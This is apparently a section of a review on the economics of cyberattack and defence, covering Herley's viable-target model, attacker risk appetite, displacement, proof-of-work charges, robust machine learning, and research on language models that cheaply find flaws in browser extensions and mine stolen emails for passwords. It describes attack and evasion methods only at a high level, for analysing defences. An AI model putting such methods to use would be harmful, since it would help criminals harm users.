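Herley calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. Let *G* be the net gain from a viable target, *C* the cost of an attack that yields nothing, and *d* the share of targets that are viable. An attacker who attacks everyone earns an average of

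*dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*

per target. This is positive only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of targets are viable, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost.

An attacker can improve his returns by choosing targets carefully, but this works less well when viable targets are rare. In one of Herley's examples, *G* is nine times *C*, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable targets, his most profitable strategy reaches 81.8% of them. If only 1% are viable, it reaches 34%. A tenfold fall in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24. He also has fewer successes to learn from when choosing whom to attack.

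By the same reasoning, a detector that stops nine attacks in ten regardless of the target leaves the attacker with the same odds as if viable targets were ten times rarer. Variety among targets also protects people. In Herley's example, splitting the viable 1% into 20 groups that each require a different attack reduces the share the attacker reaches from 34% to 2%.

*Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers' own reward processes* (Pau, 2013) describes an internet casino where attackers rented access from one another for around $50,000 for at most 24 hours. The casino estimated that an intruder could take no more than about $2,800 in that time, so an attacker who rented access and only stole payouts would lose over $47,000. This case seems to support the argument, but its figures are hard to interpret.

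Pau suggests that the attackers made some of their income from each other. If so, the rent was a cost to one criminal and revenue to another, and a high rent does not show that the attackers as a group lost money. The paper's equations also multiply the $2,800 by the number of customers, although its description of the case presents the figure as a total. If it were per customer, 18 customers would cover the rent. Pau left out the attackers' other costs for lack of data, and Herley considered published estimates of criminals' earnings little better than speculation. The argument that many attacks are unprofitable is sound, but there is little evidence of how many are.

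### Appetite for risk

Two attackers who face the same odds may choose different attacks because one tolerates more risk. Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021), in *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, studied this with real malware on a small network with a camera and an infected router. They ran 15 samples each of ransomware, a keylogger and a cryptocurrency miner, for seven minutes at a time. Three learned detectors monitored the router's system calls, its network packets, or both.

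Averaged over the three detectors, the keylogger escaped detection about 6% of the time and the ransomware about 0.26%. The cryptocurrency miner was easier to detect than the keylogger and, by assumption, less valuable, so no rational attacker would choose it. To compare the other two, Galinkin and colleagues gave an attacker who gains *v* a satisfaction, or utility, of

*u*(*v*) = (1 − *e*^(−*αv*)) / *α*

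An attacker with a positive *α* is risk-averse and values each additional dollar less than the one before. If *α* is negative, the attacker is risk-seeking and drawn to large prizes even when they are unlikely. As *α* approaches zero, only the average gain matters.

If a keylogger is worth 1, a cautious attacker (*α* = 0.04) prefers ransomware only when it is worth more than 64. An attacker who is indifferent to risk switches at about 24, and a bolder one (*α* = −0.04) switches at a little over 16. A detector that pushes cautious criminals towards keyloggers may therefore leave bolder ones using ransomware.

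The thresholds are uncertain because they depend on tiny differences between detection rates. If ransomware escaped detection 0.5% of the time instead of 0.26%, the risk-neutral threshold would fall from 24 to 12, and 15 samples are too few to tell these rates apart. The values of *α* were also assumptions. Ransomware that sent data every 45 seconds was detected almost exactly as often as ransomware that sent it every two seconds, which casts doubt on the idea that slower malware is always harder to catch.

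No attacker in this study would abstain, because he loses nothing if he is caught. A risk-averse attacker who has something to lose might refuse even a job that is profitable on average. In the earlier worked example, he might refuse the job with five primary requests, which earns 37 on average but carries an 8% chance of losing about 330.

### Attackers the model fits poorly

A state-backed group may want information or disruption, and its budget may make the cost per request irrelevant, but it can still care about detection. Galinkin and colleagues describe the most advanced attackers as patient and anxious to stay hidden, since exposure could end an operation that took months to prepare. A higher chance of detection may deter such a group more than a higher cost per request.

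Other intruders have no clear aim. Hutchings and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers leaked the passwords of Gmail accounts and watched what happened. Most visitors only looked around. A calculation of profit would not have predicted these visits, although it might predict which visitors went on to search for information they could sell.

Deterrence also works less well against one-off, high-value attacks. A botmaster who plans to use his bots for another year has future income to protect, but a thief who needs only one large payment may not mind losing everything he used to get it. The thief also sends fewer requests, so the detector has less to observe and a charge on each request adds little to his costs.

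Even an attacker who wants to make money may misjudge his chances. Herley imagines one who overestimates the number of viable targets tenfold and the gain from each fivefold, and who thinks he can pick them out 99% of the time when he can do so only 90% of the time. Even if he chose targets as well as the true figures allow, his return would be almost 7,000 times smaller than he expected. If he acted on his mistaken beliefs, he would attack too many people, and in Herley's model his failures would cost about 16 times what his successes earned.

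An overoptimistic attacker should eventually give up, but his victims suffer in the meantime, and another may replace him. Likewise, a detector deters only attackers who expect it to catch them. In one model that Pau reviews, well-protected targets do best to advertise their security, while weak ones do best to conceal theirs. A defender can advertise its security without revealing details that would help an attacker design a disguise.

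A shortage of money has the opposite effect and can prevent attacks that would pay on average. Suppose one attack in a thousand succeeds, each attempt costs $20, and a success earns $20,000. Herley calculates that an attacker who starts with $10,000, enough for 500 attempts, has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. He also can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has overestimated the opportunity.

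### Moving to another target

An attacker who finds a crime unprofitable may change his target, method, location or timing, or commit a different kind of offence. Criminologists call this displacement. Hutchings and colleagues give the example of criminals who bought airline tickets with stolen credit cards. As airlines and banks became better at detecting these payments, the criminals began to take over loyalty and business accounts, and to trick travel agents into revealing passwords for booking systems.

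The alternative may even be another part of the same company. Some merchants run fraud detection in their online shops but not in their call centres, where they also have less information about the customer. The online detector can then appear to reduce fraud while the losses move to phone orders.

Detection is still useful when it pushes criminals into other crimes. If they had known of a more profitable crime, they would presumably have been committing it already, so switching usually means lower profits or more work, and some will give up. However, a bank that measures only its own losses will overstate the benefit to society if other firms now lose more.

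### Why few recorded attacks do not prove deterrence

A defender may see few attacks for reasons other than her detector deterring them. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, point out that an attack can also disappear because it stops being profitable for reasons unrelated to the defence. Removing the defence would then do no harm, whereas attacks might return if the defence had been deterring them. The system that records attacks may also be missing them.

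The table shows how some further evidence could help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | Random audit of accepted cases | Attacks on similar services | If the defender relaxes detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector deters attackers | Finds very few | No increase | Attacks return |
| Attackers have moved elsewhere | Finds very few | Increase | Some attacks may return |
| Attackers get past the detector | Finds them | No clear pattern | Little change |
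| The attack no longer pays anywhere | Finds very few | Decrease | Little change |

An audit must be large to be informative. If investigators examine 3,000 randomly chosen accounts that the detector accepted and find no attackers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of accepted accounts are malicious. In a service with a million accounts, almost 1,000 could still belong to attackers. The investigators also need evidence that the detector did not use, such as victims' complaints or later fraud losses, because a well-disguised account may fool them too.

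The last column of the table requires an experiment. Katz and Livshits propose applying a detection rule to only a sample of traffic once the attacks it detects become rare. If the rule is obsolete, sampling saves computing time and reduces false alarms. If the rule was deterring attackers, the remaining chance of detection still deters some of them, and the defender can apply the rule to more traffic when attacks reappear.

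A simulation of this approach used about nine years of changes to the rules of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. False positives fell by about 20%, but the system missed a moderate number of attacks as a result. The simulation shows that a defender could adjust rules quickly, but not how real criminals would respond. They might take months to notice that enforcement had changed, so a short experiment could wrongly suggest that the rule had never deterred anyone.

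### Language models and the attacker's labour

If much of an attacker's cost is labour, software that does the work could make many more attacks profitable. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to use it. Because that cost is largely fixed, criminals have concentrated on software with millions of users. Variety has therefore helped protect programs with fewer users, as Herley described, but this protection weakens if a model can study each program cheaply.

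Carlini and colleagues used a model to search for weaknesses in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 cases. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed weakness and $90 per high-severity one.

These prices leave out the time spent checking reports. If each report took half an hour and the attacker valued his time at $50 an hour, labour would add $1,350 and raise the price of a serious weakness from $90 to $540. A model that could check its own reports would therefore save him more than a lower price per run would. Carlini and colleagues judged that the attack was not yet profitable, because companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of a similar type of flaw.

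Results were similar for searching stolen data. A conventional tool processed half a million emails for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its results correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but cost about $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the model was worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents. One inexpensive model already did this task better than a leading model had at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price.

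Carlini and colleagues argue that mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10% of his attempts fail, he loses only 10% of the value. This is true if a failed attempt costs him nothing. If each failure gets a valuable account blocked, a 10% failure rate could wipe out his profit, so making each detection expensive for the attacker remains useful against automated attacks.

The researchers also expected language models to rewrite malware repeatedly so that it no longer matches known signatures, but they did not test this. Rewriting it this way would take less labour, but each version would still have to work and get past detectors that look at behaviour. Newer models have superseded the ones in the study, so its conclusion that some attacks were too expensive applies to the prices and abilities of early 2025. Models can take over much of the searching and writing, but people may still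 have to do other work, such as collecting the money. An updated estimate would need the full cost of each successful attack, including that work and any failed attempts.

### Charging attackers for each attempt

A defender can also raise the cost per request directly. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) proposes making every unfamiliar device solve a computational puzzle before it can use a service. The device has to try many inputs to a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, until one gives a suitable result. The service can check the answer with a single calculation. The proposal also includes delays, fake resources that waste the attacker's time, and useless data that the attacker has to download.

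Leaving out the useless data, the attacker's cost for *N* attempts is

*N*(1 + *ρ*)(2^(*d*−1)*h* + *δV*)

where *ρ* is the number of fake resources per real one, *d* the difficulty of the puzzle, *h* the cost of one hash, *δ* the delay and *V* the value of the attacker's time. Singh and colleagues consider 10,000 attempts with a difficulty of 20, an eight-second delay, 0.3 fake resources per real one, and time worth $50 an hour. They put the total at about $147, with $3.20 for computing and $144 for waiting. But their formula and inputs actually give $0.32 for computing and $1,444 for waiting.

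Almost the entire charge is therefore for time, which is the part an attacker can most easily avoid. The delays add up to about 29 hours, but a program can wait while its owner does something else, and dividing the attempts among 100 bots would cut the wait to about 17 minutes. The puzzle itself costs about 0.0025 cents per attempt, and an attacker using stolen machines doesn't pay for the electricity.

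The defender would need puzzles about 400 times harder to raise the computing charge to one cent. Singh and colleagues report that a small legitimate device solves the current puzzle in 4.4 milliseconds, so it would need nearly two seconds for the harder one. The real delay could be much longer, because their figure implies that this cheap device hashes at about a quarter of the speed they assume for an attacker's processor, which may be too fast. Devices with a trusted certificate can skip the puzzle, but the service has to issue the certificates and keep them from being stolen.

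The researchers tested the system on 20 small devices in a lab. Password guessing became 32 times slower but still succeeded 62% of the time, while the success rate for data theft fell to 8%. An attacker who combined several countermeasures was slowed only by a factor of 4.2 but used eight times the resources. The researchers concluded that such an attacker would lose money on targets worth less than $500. On the strictest setting, 2.7% of legitimate requests failed, even though the system does not try to classify anyone as malicious.

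Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does little against an attack that needs only one attempt, an insider who already has access, or a state with an almost unlimited budget. They also note that politically motivated attackers may accept the cost, and they recommend combining the system with a detector. A charge per attempt is most useful when the attacker needs many attempts, for example to hide his main activity among a large amount of cover activity. Even then, the charge must be high enough to matter to an attacker who uses other people's computers.

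### When a more robust detector is worth its cost

Defenders must also calculate profit, because detectors that are harder to evade usually make more mistakes on ordinary cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not train their models to withstand evasion. It compares an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*, and assumes that a share *p* of all cases are attacks. It also assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other cases.

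If an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ, the two models are equally good when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)*c*ₙ + *pc*ₐ = (1 − *A* + *z*)((1 − *p*)*c*ₙ + *pc*ₐ)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to

*z* = *pA*

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks. The robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Many of the robust detectors described earlier lost more than that.

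The answer changes if attacks are frequent or do much more harm than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

*z* = *pkA* / (1 − *p* + *pk*)

The table gives this loss in percentage points for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of cases that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
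|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 87 |

The largest values show that when attacks are common and very harmful, lost accuracy is unlikely to make a robust detector a bad investment, but they do not mean that a detector with 8% accuracy would be useful.

Robust training also adds expense, since Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Suppose it costs an extra $1 million and the model will handle 100 million cases, which adds one cent per case. With 1% attacks, equal error costs and an accuracy loss of 0.5 points, robustness prevents 0.45 errors per 100 cases. The extra training therefore pays for itself only if each error costs more than about $2.20.

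Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures first, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, replacing the model regularly so that old disguises stop working, and auditing random cases to estimate *p*. They also point out that attackers often have easier options than attacking a model, such as using readily available packing tools to scramble a malware program's contents. In the 2025 version of their paper, they kept the same break-even calculation and still advised most companies against robust training.

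Malware and fraud detection are among the most likely exceptions. Packing a program disguises it, so antivirus companies face constant evasion even if few criminals use machine learning to achieve it. Raff and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers extracted a list of harmless-looking text from the antivirus product Cylance and added it to malicious files, which Cylance then accepted. Raff and colleagues consider robust learning one of the few viable remedies. They also recommend it for the most exposed models of banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, and they expect evasion to become more attractive as other weaknesses disappear.

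Accuracy alone is a poor guide for these organisations because it does not separate false alarms from missed attacks. The smaller-allowance version of Chen and colleagues' cost-aware Twitter spam detector would add 11,600 false alarms per million legitimate cases. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the detector must prevent at least 116 more attacks to be worthwhile. It would do so only if the higher cost of disguise stopped enough attackers.

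Katz and Livshits illustrate the cost of false alarms with a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research company, that put the average cost of responding to inaccurate security information at $1.27 million a year. The surveyed organisations considered only 19% of alerts reliable and investigated 4%. If staff already ignore most alerts, additional ones may cause them to miss real attacks.

The break-even calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although a detector that makes attacks unprofitable should reduce *p*. If attacks become rare after a defender introduces a robust detector, she could switch a small random share of cases back to the ordinary detector and see whether attacks return before deciding whether to replace the robust one.
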